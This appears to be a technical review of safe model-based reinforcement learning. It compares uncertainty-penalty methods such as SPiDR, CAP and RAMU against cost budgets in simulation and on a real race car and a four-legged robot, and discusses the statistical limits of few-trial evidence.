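| Method | Episodes | Return | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP, adaptive | 100 | 1456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
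| CAP, λ = 10 | 100 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| CAP, λ = 1 | 100 | 1092.9 | 111.5 | 0 |
| CAP, λ = 0.1 | 100 | 1774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 |
| CAP, λ = 0 | 100 | 1588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100 | 670.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1436.8 | 150.7 | 108.0 |
| FOCOPS | 100 | 456.0 | 84.6 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1591.4 | 160.2 | 202.8 |

The main comparison is 1.7 violations for CAP against 108 and 202.8 for the other two methods, but those ran for ten times as many episodes. CAP's advantage is smaller but still clear as a share of episodes, at 1.7 per cent against 10.8 and 20.3. After 100 episodes each, CAP has the most violations, and the others have none because they have not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. For someone training on a real machine, the useful figure is probably the number of violations before the policy becomes good. PPO-Lagrangian committed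 108 violations before reaching roughly the return that CAP reached with 1.7.

The rows with different weights are better evidence for the penalty itself, because nothing else changes between them. With λ = 0 the planner kept to the limit in its model but broke it in 80 of 100 real episodes. With λ = 1 it never broke the limit. The penalty also lowered return, as λ = 1 left a quarter of the budget unused and with λ = 10 the robot hardly moved. Adaptive weighting recovered most of the unused budget but allowed a few violations, as the update rule suggests it would. Ma and colleagues did not try a lower budget without a penalty, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty works better than that simpler precaution.

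The racing game was harder. The car's only input is a 64 × 64 image of a random track, each step in which any wheel skids has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. CAP broke the limit in 93.3 of 200 episodes. FOCOPS broke it in 172 of 200 and had a lower return. PPO-Lagrangian had 101.3 violations and then learned to stand still, with a return of −3.2 compared with 21.7 for CAP.

A fixed weight of 1 cut the violations to 30.3, but the return fell to 6.2. The update rule explains part of the difference. Measured cost can't be negative, so with a limit of zero, λ can never fall. It started at 0.1 and rose only when there was a skid. When no violation is acceptable, starting λ low and waiting for violations to raise it is the wrong approach.

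### A guarantee during learning

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), learns on the true system without giving up the guarantee. It also adds λ times an ensemble's uncertainty to the cost, but uses the result to decide when to stop a risky run. It requires a cautious policy that is already known to be safe. Before each action, SOOPER adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the new policy takes this one action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

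Suppose the budget is 25 and the run has cost 10 so far. The new policy may act if the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 12, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 16. The weight therefore takes effect before the limit is broken, whereas CAP adjusts its weight afterwards. Under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.

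The proof again needs a very large weight, λ, which is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) and inversely proportional to the size of the random noise in the system. With γ = 0.99, four state components in metres, noise of 1 centimetre and the remaining constants set to 1, λ is 29,700 per metre, so an uncertainty of 1 millimetre adds about 30 to the cost of a single step. Wendl and colleagues varied λ in a test on the cart-pole task. As expected, larger values kept the cost within the limit more reliably but earned less reward. The loss of reward was modest, perhaps because an excessive penalty only brings in the cautious policy sooner and never leaves training without an acceptable policy.

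They also trained a policy entirely on two million recorded steps of a navigation task, using MOPO's penalty and a solver that enforces the cost limit. The policy met the limit and still performed the task reasonably well. This is encouraging for offline use, though the experiment covered only one task and used a great deal of data.

A program cannot learn what an accident looks like from recordings that contain none. For this case, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the program a rule for recognising unsafe states. The method trains seven models, keeps the five most accurate and assigns a simulated step a cost of 1 if any of the five predicts an unsafe next state. Disagreement about harmless details does not add to the cost. However, if all five models wrongly predict a safe state, the step has a cost of 0, no matter how uncertain they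 are about the details.

### Limiting the model error instead

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, leave the cost alone and restrict how much training relies on the model. Their starting point is a policy π whose real cost is known from recent runs. For a changed policy π′, they prove that

C(π′) ≤ C(π) + (change in cost according to the model) + 4bε/(1 − γ),

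with ε = ε_π ε_m + γ(ε_π² + 2ε_π ε_m)/(1 − γ).

Here ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities and ε_m is the largest model error, both measured in total variation. The constant b bounds the one-step errors in the model's value function. If the policy does not change, ε_π is zero and the model error drops out, since the same policy has the same real cost whatever the model predicts. A policy reached by small steps from one whose real cost has been measured is therefore less exposed to model error than a policy trained from scratch in a simulator.

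The bound is too loose to use directly. With γ = 0.99, b = 1, a policy change of 0.01 and a model error of 0.1, the last term is about 84, while the largest possible cost return is 100. The practical algorithm therefore drops the term and controls the quantities it depends on. It limits each policy change and mixes in real data to keep the average disagreement over the training data below a threshold. If the ensemble's disagreement is twice the threshold, at least half of the data must be real. The algorithm also ends each simulated run once the accumulated disagreement reaches a second threshold. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly simulates only where its ensemble's uncertainty is low enough.

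On three tasks with simulated running robots, the algorithm matched the performance of model-free methods while using 10 to 20 times fewer real samples. It kept to the limit slightly less well during training, as one would expect when the constraint contains no margin for the remaining error. Because it learned quickly, it still accumulated less cost in total. On the task in which a four-legged robot runs between walls, it accumulated a cost of 18,000 before reaching a good, safe policy, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for the three constrained alternatives. These averages come from four runs of the new method and two of each alternative. Early trials on Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks, went badly, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to the robot's inability to observe the whole state.

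### Uncertain places and dangerous places

The penalty can also fail in partly observed tasks. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detected with a laser range finder. A planner chose actions by the predicted distance to the goal plus a risk term. Without the risk term, 26 per cent of runs ended in a collision. With ensemble disagreement as the risk term, the rate rose to 30 per cent at λ = 1 and 34 per cent at λ = 5. With a small network trained on past collisions as the risk term instead, the rate fell to 14 per cent.

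Obstacles were fairly easy for the models to predict once the robot had seen them, and the models disagreed more in open space. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 overall, and slightly negative near moving obstacles. Avoiding disagreement could therefore push the robot towards the obstacles.

This is a serious objection to using disagreement as a measure of danger, but CAP and SPiDR add disagreement to an ordinary cost. That cost still counts every predicted collision, so the penalty only has to cover errors in the prediction. Wang's planner had no collision cost and used disagreement in its place. The increase is also modest given that, with 200 runs per setting, each rate is uncertain by six or seven points either way. Wang limits the claim to partly observed systems with sharp cost boundaries. The result does show that a disagreement penalty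 would use up much of the cost budget on harmless open space in that arena.

### When the penalty corrects a different fault

A penalty can also improve results for reasons unrelated to model error. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in offline training with the true dynamics, which reduced the penalties to zero, as a perfect model should. Performance collapsed on most tasks, although a perfect model should have improved it. The score of MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one dataset for a one-legged hopper and from 87.7 to 7.2 on one for a two-legged walker. Performance fell much less on HalfCheetah. Since all such methods are identical without their penalties, the result also applies to MOPO.

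The cause is that offline methods usually simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. The program learns the value of each state from the reward there plus its current estimate for the next state. Some states, called "edge-of-reach" states, can be reached only on the last step of a run. The program uses its estimates for these states but never corrects them, because no run continues from there. Training then favours policies that lead to whichever of these states has the most inflated estimate, and the inflation spreads backwards to other states. In a simple two-dimensional test, supplying correct values for just 0.4 per cent of the states was enough to fix the problem.

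Uncertainty penalties help because edge states tend to lie far from the recordings, where the models also disagree. Sims and colleagues conclude that this accidental benefit is probably the main one on the standard benchmarks. They add that the benchmark models are very accurate and that model error could matter more elsewhere. Success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that disagreement corrects for model error.

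Their experiments concern reward, but the same fault could affect a learned cost value, and training would then favour states whose future cost that value underestimates. This does not explain CAP's results, because the linear programme covers the whole horizon exactly and the planner for HalfCheetah adds up predicted costs over 30 steps without a learned value at the end. The drop from 80 violations to none must have come from the penalty's effect on the predicted costs. SPiDR's long simulated runs also avoid most of the problem.

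When only reward matters, long simulated runs can make the penalty unnecessary. The estimate at the end of an H-step run has weight γ^H, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.95 after 5 steps and less than 0.01 after 500. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, simulated hundreds of steps, used disagreement only to decide when to stop, and matched the leading penalised methods across 33 sets of recordings. Their policies maximise average reward over the plausible models and can try something unfamiliar to find out whether it works. In one of their examples, the recordings cover only one of two options, and the policy tries the other before settling on the better one. A safety budget has to restrict such trials when the untried option might damage the machine.

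## Experiments that move a policy from one simulator to another

To test SPiDR, an experimenter trains a policy in one family of simulators and then runs it in a different environment. The easiest choice is a second simulator with different dynamics, which is called a sim-to-sim test. The experimenter can run a dangerous policy there thousands of times without breaking anything, and so can measure its true cost almost exactly. They can also train another policy directly in the second simulator to see how much reward was available. Neither is practical on a real robot. But the experimenter also decides how the simulators differ, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

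### Six tasks with a deliberate gap

As and colleagues used six tasks. Four come from the Real-World RL (RWRL) benchmark, which adds safety limits and changes in dynamics to standard simulated robots. The fifth, PointGoal2, comes from Safety Gym, and the sixth is the simulated version of the race car task. In several of the tasks, the training simulators differ in a motor's gear, the factor that converts a control signal into force.

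| Task | What incurs a cost | Randomised in training | Changed only in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartpoleSwingup | Cart too far along its track | Motor gear | Pole length |
| WalkerWalk | Joints moving too fast | Motor gear | Torso length |
| QuadrupedRun | Joint angles beyond their limits | Gears of the lift and extend motors | Torso density, friction, gear of the yaw motors |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint angles beyond their limits | Gears of the hip motors | Friction, gear of the knee motors |
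| PointGoal2 | Hitting vases, entering hazard zones | Motor gears | Damping, mass |
| RaceCar | Hitting obstacles, leaving the arena | Settings such as throttle | Tyre forces, detailed motor dynamics |

The gaps differ a lot in size and kind. In PointGoal2, damping is fixed in training, but in testing it is 60 to 100 per cent of that value for sliding and 70 to 100 per cent for turning. Mass is up to 5 per cent higher in testing. Less damping and more mass both make the robot harder to stop, so these changes make it harder to stay safe. In QuadrupedRun, the changes can be increases or decreases, and the gear of the yaw motors ranges from half to double its training value.

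RaceCar has a different kind of gap, because the test simulator uses a fuller set of equations.

### Results against the budget

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with RAMU, domain randomisation and "nominal" training, which uses a single simulator at its standard settings. They trained each method with five random seeds. SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks, whereas nominal training and domain randomisation exceeded it every time. RAMU, which gives extra weight to the models that predict high costs, did about as well as SPiDR on the four RWRL tasks. On RaceCar it did clearly worse, and only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

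The RaceCar result may be due to a limit on how cautious RAMU can be. Its cost estimate is a weighted average over five models, so it can never exceed the highest cost that any of them predicts. SPiDR has no such limit, so an experimenter can raise λ until the car drives slowly enough. Better models don't explain SPiDR's result, because both methods trained without tyre forces.

### How far domain randomisation's failure depends on the design

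Domain randomisation failed on tasks where experimenters varied one set of parameters in training and changed others in testing. Queeney and Benosman, whose design As and colleagues adapted, measured how much this mismatch matters. They used five RWRL tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a budget of 100. After training, they varied one parameter, such as pole length, which went from 0.75 to 1.25 around a training value of 1.

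They tried two versions of domain randomisation. One varied the same parameter as the test, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different parameter, such as the pole's mass instead of its length. They also tested adversarial training, in which an opponent that tries to maximise cost takes control 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | Cases within the budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
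| One training simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

A case is one trained policy in one test environment, and reward and cost are relative to training in one simulator. Randomising the wrong parameter was barely better than not randomising at all. Randomising the right one raised the share of safe cases by 25 percentage points, though about a quarter of the cases were still unsafe. SPiDR's six tasks are much closer to randomising the wrong parameter, so they show that domain randomisation fails when it doesn't cover what will change, not that it always fails.

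In the throttle test on RaceCar, widening the training range never made domain randomisation safe, which fits the same pattern. As and colleagues accept that a wider range can improve safety on some problems. But the four ranges in this test, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, are all centred on 0.5, so each widening adds weaker cars as well as stronger ones, and the average over simulators may hardly change. A penalty on disagreement would change much more. If the car's next speed depends linearly on the throttle parameter, the variance of that speed across simulators is 16 times larger for the widest range than for the narrowest.

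### Reading the scores with their spread

Each method in the RAMU comparison has 25 policies, from five seeds on each of five tasks, so one policy failing in every test environment changes a method's result by four points. The 80 per cent for RAMU and 76 per cent for well-chosen domain randomisation are too close to rank with confidence, but the difference between 55 and 76 per cent is more convincing. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) reports that a method based on worst-case models was safe in 87 per cent of test environments, against 80 per cent for RAMU. That difference was statistically significant, though RAMU earned slightly more reward.

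As and colleagues report the mean cost over five seeds and its standard error, but an engineer deploys a single policy, which can exceed the budget even when the mean is below it. Suppose the budget is 100 and five policies have a mean cost of 90 with a standard error of 5. With only five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is wide, from about 76 to 104. The individual policies have a standard deviation of about 11, so if their costs are normally distributed, nearly one in five would exceed the budget.

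The cost is also averaged over the test settings. In PointGoal2, for example, the evaluation draws damping and mass at random, so a policy can be within the budget on average and still exceed it on the most slippery version of the task. This effect can be large. RAMU's average cost was about half that of ordinary training, yet a fifth of its cases were unsafe. The share of safe cases is therefore closer than the average cost to what an engineer with one particular machine needs to know.

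### Why a penalty on motor disagreement can help with pole length

SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget, which is surprising. Pole length is the same in every training simulator, so the penalty contains no direct information about it.

In the cart-pole, the force on the cart is the gear times the control signal. When the simulators differ only in gear, their predicted speeds after one short step differ in proportion to the signal, so doubling the signal roughly quadruples the variance. With no signal, the predictions are the same. The penalty therefore increases with motor use, and it is higher in states where the motor affects the motion more.

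Penalising forceful actions would improve safety on many tasks, whatever the source of the error. A gentler policy keeps the cart nearer the middle of its track, which leaves room to recover if the pole behaves unexpectedly. But the penalty helps only when forceful actions are the dangerous ones. If a robot had to brake hard to avoid a collision, the penalty would discourage braking.

The six-task comparison shows that SPiDR's penalty works on these tasks, but not that measuring disagreement was necessary. It omits simpler methods that might also have worked, such as penalising the size of the control signal directly, without an ensemble, or training with a smaller cost budget.

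### Sensitivity to the penalty weight and the solver

To test how carefully λ has to be chosen, As and colleagues used CartpoleBalance, in which the pole starts upright and the policy has to keep it there. They tried nine values of λ from 0 to 0.95 and sizes of variation in motor gear from 350 to 500, in the simulator's units. With λ = 0.6, the cost was within the budget at every size tested, but the policy lost some reward, and how much it lost depended on the size of the variation.

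One value of λ can cover several gaps partly because the variance grows as the training range widens. If these figures are the widths of the training range, which is what the same symbol means in the throttle test, going from 350 to 500 doubles the variance for a given control signal, and so doubles the penalty without any change in λ. This helps only when the gap is in a parameter that the training simulators vary. If the pole became longer in testing but not in training, the penalty would stay the same, and λ would have to be larger to compensate.

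The main experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, with a solver called CRPO that switches between raising reward and lowering cost. A further test on CartpoleBalance used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm common in robotics, with a solver called Sauté RL that keeps a running total of each episode's cost and penalises reward once the total exceeds the budget. Sauté RL is stricter than a limit on the average cost because it is designed to keep individual episodes within the budget with high probability. The policy trained with λ = 0 still exceeded the budget in testing, so a stricter limit on simulated cost evidently does not make up for simulating the wrong system. As λ rose towards 1, the cost came within the budget with a small loss of reward.

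### How many simulators the ensemble needs

Theorem C.8, which relates disagreement to model error, needs hundreds of thousands of samples even in the three-state example, but a handful was enough in practice. As and colleagues tested ensembles of 1 to 128 members, doubling the size each time, on WalkerWalk, QuadrupedRun and HumanoidWalk. With 8 or more members, the cost was within the budget on all three tasks. Reward hardly changed as the ensemble grew.

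An ensemble of one has zero variance, so SPiDR with one member is just domain randomisation. Slightly larger ensembles also understate the variance if the program divides by n when computing it, as the proof does. The computed variance is then, on average, (n − 1)/n times the true variance, which is 50 per cent for two members, 75 per cent for four and 88 per cent for eight. Going from two members to eight therefore has an effect similar to raising λ by three quarters. A small ensemble with a larger λ might also have been safe, although its estimates would be noisier.

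With up to 32 members, training took only slightly longer than with domain randomisation, because the extra predictions run in parallel on a graphics card. A full run of 5 million steps with SAC or 200 million with PPO took less than an hour on a single card.

The method also worked for a policy that takes only images as input. In this version of CartpoleSwingup, the policy receives the last three camera frames, in greyscale at 64 × 64 pixels. The program still computes the penalty from the simulator's exact positions and speeds, which the policy does not receive. The cost stayed within the budget in the test simulator. Training took about 33 minutes with the penalty and 30 without, and most of that time was spent training the networks that estimate future reward and cost.

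The ensemble predicts physical quantities, and only the policy has to interpret images. This avoids a problem with models that predict compressed image summaries, whose disagreement can be almost unrelated to their error. The ensemble can work with physical quantities because the penalty is needed only during training, when the exact state is available. However, the test changed the cart-pole's dynamics but not the appearance of the images, so it does not cover the visual differences between a simulator and a real camera.

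### Whether the penalty covered the measured error

To check the central inequality directly, As and colleagues measured each policy's cost in a second simulator, used for testing, and subtracted its average cost in the training simulators. Compared with SPiDR, domain randomisation underestimated the cost on every task. They then compared the size of the gap between test and training costs with the penalty, which is λ times the disagreement along the policy's simulated runs. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, though only slightly on HumanoidWalk.

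A single finished policy that meets the budget with the penalty included is safe if the penalty is at least as large as the simulators' underestimate of its cost. Suppose the budget is 100 and the penalty adds 30, so the simulated cost can be at most 70. If the simulators underestimate the cost by 10, the true cost is at most 80, which is at least 20 below the budget.

The check is weaker than the assumption in the theorem, which requires the penalty to cover the possible error at every state and action. The penalty can be large enough in total even if it is far too small at some states and actions, provided it is too large at others. The same values of λ might then fail for a policy that spends more time where the penalty is too small, and training tends to move the policy towards states and actions with high reward and a low penalty. The measurement is therefore evidence that the policies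 in the experiment are safe, but not that every policy training might have returned would be safe.

### How much reward the penalty cost

The 20 units left over in that example are wasted, since a bolder policy could have used them to earn more reward. This would explain why SPiDR did well on both measures in HumanoidWalk. The penalty there barely exceeded the error, so little of the budget went unused, and the reward was close to the best achievable in the test simulator. As and colleagues also describe the reward on QuadrupedRun, WalkerWalk and RaceCar as competitive with the best achievable. They do not say this of CartpoleSwingup or PointGoal2, which suggests that SPiDR fell further short of the best achievable reward on those tasks.

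The reward functions probably explain this. On RaceCar, the car earns reward for each reduction in its distance to the goal. Before discounting, these reductions add up to the total distance gained over a run, however fast the car drives. A slower car mainly loses some of the bonus for time spent near the goal. PointGoal2 also rewards progress, but a new goal appears as soon as the robot reaches the current one. A robot that moves at half the speed reaches about half as many goals, so moving cautiously reduces reward in proportion to the speed lost.

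On the cart-pole, the simulators disagree most when the pole is near upright, which is where the task requires it to be. Swinging the pole up also takes force. The policy therefore cannot avoid the penalty by choosing another route, as a car can by driving around an uncertain patch.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Domain randomisation seems the natural choice because it is the same method with λ = 0, but some of its reward comes from breaking the limit. The best policy in the test simulator is trained on that simulator, which SPiDR never uses in training, so part of the difference would remain even with a perfect penalty. The loss due to the penalty itself probably lies between the two estimates.

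Caution can increase reward, because a policy that handles changed dynamics badly tends to do the task badly too. Queeney and Benosman found that RAMU earned 8 per cent more reward than ordinary constrained training in altered test environments. But when they raised RAMU's average assumed model error from 5 to 10 and then 20 per cent on Walker Run and Quadruped Run, safety became more reliable and total reward fell. They settled on 10 per cent, which gave good safety without a meaningful loss of reward.

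Their choice of tasks also made a small loss more likely. For each task, they considered four safety limits and picked the strictest one at which a standard constrained algorithm still earned as much reward in training as an unconstrained one, or came closest to doing so. Meeting the limit in the training simulator therefore required giving up almost no reward from the start. On a task where every gain in reward uses up some of the safety budget, the same caution would reduce reward more.

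### What the experimenter already knows

In a sim-to-sim test, people have modelled both systems. The walking robots are trained and tested in the same physics engine, with different parameter values. Both versions model contact in the same way and treat the robot's parts as rigid, so contact modelling and rigidity cannot contribute to the gap. RaceCar is a harder test because the equations differ between training and testing, but engineers understand tyre forces well enough to simulate them. A real machine also has faults that nobody has modelled, and success on six chosen gaps is weak evidence about the size of an unknown one.

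The choice of λ is a more immediate concern. Zero-shot transfer requires choosing it without seeing the true system, but in these experiments the test simulator is always available. On CartpoleBalance, 0.6 stands out only once the test costs for all nine values are known. An engineer with only the training simulators would have had no reason to prefer it to 0.1. Tangri and Calliess, who tested SPiDR on three other simulated tasks, likewise chose its λ by trying several values on the test simulator. They found it safe but less rewarding than their own method. A stricter experiment would fix λ on one pair of simulators and then measure cost on a second pair with a different gap.

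## Trials on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on the real remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. They trained every policy in simulation and then measured its cost on the real machine. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both. Domain randomisation stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it in reality, where its cost was 6.2 times SPiDR's on the car and 26.1 times on the Go1.

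These results are stronger evidence than transfer between simulators. How much stronger depends on how the team chose λ and how much a few runs can show.

### The robots and their costs

| | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal behind three tyres | Follow commands to walk and turn |
| Cost | Kinetic energy on hitting a tyre, plus 1 per step outside the arena | 1 per step in which any joint is near the end of its range |
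| Policies per method | 5, each from a different random seed | 5, each from a different random seed |
| Real trials per policy | 5 | 10 |

The car's collision cost is its kinetic energy, so a crash at 2 metres per second has four times the cost of one at 1 metre per second. Driving more slowly therefore reduces the cost of each hit, and probably also the number of tyres the car hits.

A motion-capture system tracks the car's position and heading, and a filter estimates its speed from those measurements. As and colleagues treat the position, heading and speed as the car's full state, since the goal and the tyres never move. But Wendl and colleagues, who raced a car on a very similar task, report delays in the motors and the measurements. A delay acts as a hidden variable, which the safety proof does not allow for.

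For the Go1, a joint counts as near its limit once it passes three quarters of its maximum or minimum angle. If it can turn 40 degrees either way, for example, the cost starts at 30. This is meant to stop the legs from hitting each other, which can happen before any joint reaches its limit and can damage the robot or make it fall. The robot measures joint angles accurately, which is why As and colleagues chose them. But the cost is only a proxy for harm, because a joint can pass the threshold without touching anything, and a robot can fall with all its joints well inside their ranges.

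The robot received gentle commands to move on flat ground at up to 0.45 metres per second forwards or backwards and 0.2 sideways. Each command lasted 1,000 control steps, after which the robot received roughly the reverse command for another 1,000. Every policy received the same sequence, so the comparison is fair, but the sequence covers only a narrow range of situations.

Both costs jump at a threshold, so neither robot meets the proof's assumption that future cost changes smoothly with the state. The trials are therefore much stronger evidence that the method works on these machines than they are for the theorem.

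### Why the cautious car earned more reward

On the car, SPiDR earned more reward and incurred less cost than domain randomisation. As and colleagues explain that the car trained with domain randomisation often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policies stopped there.

Overshooting the goal loses a lot of reward, because the reward function gives a bonus of 1 for every step within 0.3 metres of it. The published rewards are on a scale that runs to 150, so most of a good score must come from this bonus rather than from the distance gained.

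Suppose the car takes 60 control steps per second, the rate Wendl and colleagues report for their car. If it crosses the middle of the goal area at 2 metres per second, it is inside for 0.3 seconds and earns a bonus of 18. If it stops there for two seconds, it earns 120. In simulation, a policy can drive fast and still earn the larger bonus by braking at the last moment. On the real track, the car probably didn't slow down as the model predicted, so it lost the bonus.

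So the slower policy's higher reward depends on the task. Here the model error that made the fast car unsafe also made it miss the goal. In a race where reward depends on lap time, a slower policy would lose reward even if the faster one sometimes crashed.

### Why the Go1 lost little

The Go1's reward fell by a similar amount between simulation and reality for SPiDR and domain randomisation. The team also published 75 videos, five for each of 15 policies, and saw no noticeable loss of walking quality with SPiDR.

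This is probably because the robot earns its reward by following commands, none of which require high speed. It can walk at 0.45 metres per second without swinging its legs near their limits, so the penalty rules out movements that the task hardly needs. A command to gallop or climb would be a harder test of how much the penalty reduces the reward.

Domain randomisation incurred 26 times SPiDR's cost, although the robot still walked well. When cost is counted only past a threshold, a small error can produce a large total. Suppose a joint swings to 29 degrees on every stride in simulation and the threshold is 30. If the real joint swings 2 degrees further, it incurs a cost on every stride. The ratio also compares the two methods with each other, not with the budget, so part of it may reflect how far below the budget SPiDR stayed.

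As and colleagues show what the penalty responds to at eight moments in one run of a four-legged robot. The disagreement was 0.2 or less at six of them and rose to 0.66 and 0.86 at the other two, when the robot was stumbling or flipping over. Disagreement matched danger better here than in the obstacle arena, where Wang found the two almost unrelated. A fall involves fast motion and sudden contacts, which simulators with different parameters predict differently. However, this is a single run chosen as an illustration.

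### The comparison with RAMU and the repetition with PPO

RAMU, which gives more weight to models with high predicted costs, followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The two methods had performed about equally well in the simulated walking tasks.

As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it trains in a single simulator at its standard settings, so the policy never has to walk under other settings. They also used RAMU's default settings and didn't combine it with domain randomisation. They say a combination of the two might have transferred better.

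If they are right, this comparison reflects the effect of randomisation more than that of the penalty. Domain randomisation without a penalty lost about as much reward as SPiDR on the real robot, which is unlikely if the robot had fallen in most trials. It seems that randomisation kept the robot from falling and the penalty kept its joints away from their limits. A version of RAMU with randomised simulators would be a fairer comparison, and nobody has yet shown that SPiDR would beat it.

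The quality of the simulator matters too. The Go1 policies were trained in MuJoCo Playground, which As and colleagues cite as having already been used to train policies for real robots. The simulator's error was therefore probably moderate from the start, unlike in the 2018 work that He and Xu cite, where engineers first had to improve the motor model.

The team then repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO in place of SAC. SPiDR again met the budget on the robot, while domain randomisation met it only in simulation. This makes it unlikely that the first result was specific to SAC. The repeat doesn't test a new sim-to-real gap, since the robot, the task and the simulator were the same.

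### Training the car with a smaller budget

On the real car, As and colleagues tested policies trained with a lower budget, either 7.5 or 0, instead of the penalty. Lowering the budget reduced the real cost, but neither version met the limit.

When the budget was 0, training never found a policy that met it, even in simulation. Solvers of this kind often struggle with a zero budget. The trial therefore didn't test how a policy with no simulated cost would behave on the track.

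Such a policy could still have crashed. A car that narrowly misses every tyre in every simulator has a simulated cost of zero, and so does one that passes slowly and far away. A budget cannot go below zero, so even the strictest budget allows both. The penalty still has an effect when the simulated cost is zero, because it applies to actions with uncertain results even if they never lead to a simulated crash.

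The comparison covers only two budgets, and its cost scale runs to 300, compared with 100 in the main car experiment. That is odd if a lower budget makes the car safer, and suggests that the two experiments differed in some other way. The team also did not test enlarging the obstacles in simulation, a precaution many engineers would try first. This would add clearance directly, without an ensemble or a penalty weight. It wouldn't help with errors unrelated to obstacles, but on this track it might have provided much of the same benefit.

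### What five or ten trials can establish

The budget limits an expected cost, and a few trials give only a rough estimate of it. If the costs of single runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then one can be 95 per cent confident that the expected cost is below

(average of the runs) + t × s/√n,

where n is the number of runs and t allows for having estimated s from the same runs. The added margin is 0.95s for five runs and 0.58s for ten. With a budget of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the average has to be below 15.5 after five runs, or below 19.2 after ten. An average of 20 is within the budget but proves little in either case.

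However, crash costs don't follow a bell curve. A car may finish most runs at zero cost and have one high-cost collision. Suppose a crash has a cost of 100, every other run has a cost of zero, and none of the n test runs ends in a crash. If the true crash rate is q, the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the upper bound on the crash rate at 95 per cent confidence.

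| Runs without a crash | Highest crash rate still plausible | Expected cost at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45 |
| 10 | 26% | 26 |
| 25 | 11% | 11 |
| 50 | 6% | 6 |

With a budget of 25, ten perfect runs are not quite enough, and it takes eleven. If a crash has a cost of 200, it takes 23 perfect runs.

As and colleagues tested five policies for each method, which makes 25 runs on the car and 50 on the Go1. But runs of the same policy are not independent evidence about the training method, because they share that policy's weaknesses. If one policy in five cuts a corner too closely, more runs of the other four won't reveal it. The sample size for judging whether the next training run will produce a safe policy is therefore five. By the same formula, five safe policies out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

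The comparison between the methods is more reliable, because the differences are so large. If all five domain-randomised policies had higher costs than all five SPiDR policies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252. The trials are therefore good evidence that the penalty reduces real cost. They are weaker evidence that a particular policy meets its budget, and weaker still that it would do so on a different floor, with a worn tyre or with a new arrangement of obstacles.

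### Choosing the penalty weight on the robot

The weight λ has to come from somewhere, and As and colleagues describe how they set it:

1. Record the typical disagreement v during training in simulation.
2. Choose a range of weights that makes the penalty λv roughly as large as the ordinary cost, taken to be about 1 per step.
3. Test the largest weight in the range on the real robot, then lower it step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget.

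For a typical disagreement of 0.02, the second step gives a λ of about 50, which makes the penalty about 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, this adds up to about 100, so to stay within a budget of 25 the policy has to keep the disagreement below a quarter of its typical value.

The car trials used weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, with five policies at each weight. At 45 the car stayed within its budget and still did the task well. The Go1 needed much smaller weights, in the range 0 to 0.1, so finding the right weight for one robot is little help in choosing it for another.

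The engineer uses trials on the real robot to choose λ, so one could object that this is not zero-shot transfer. As and colleagues reply that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that the engineer can choose such a value by knowing how faithful the simulator is. The later trials are then needed only to recover reward.

The reply is right that a large enough penalty guarantees safety, provided that some policy can still meet the budget, but it is hard to know how large is enough. The first two steps match the penalty to the size of the ordinary cost, and neither uses any information about the real machine. Fitting the car with worn tyres would make it harder to stop but would not change the disagreement among the simulators, so the procedure would give the same range of weights. An engineer who knows that a simulator is good still has no formula for turning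 that knowledge into a weight of 65 instead of 30 or 200. In its conference slides, the team calls disagreement "a good heuristic", which is more accurate than calling it a guarantee.

One could at least start from the largest weight that still lets training find an acceptable policy. Ma and colleagues did something close to this when they halved λ until their grid problems had a solution. This rule requires only the simulator and removes some of the guesswork. It still cannot prove that the policy is safe, because an error that all the simulators share may require a penalty too large for training to find an acceptable policy.

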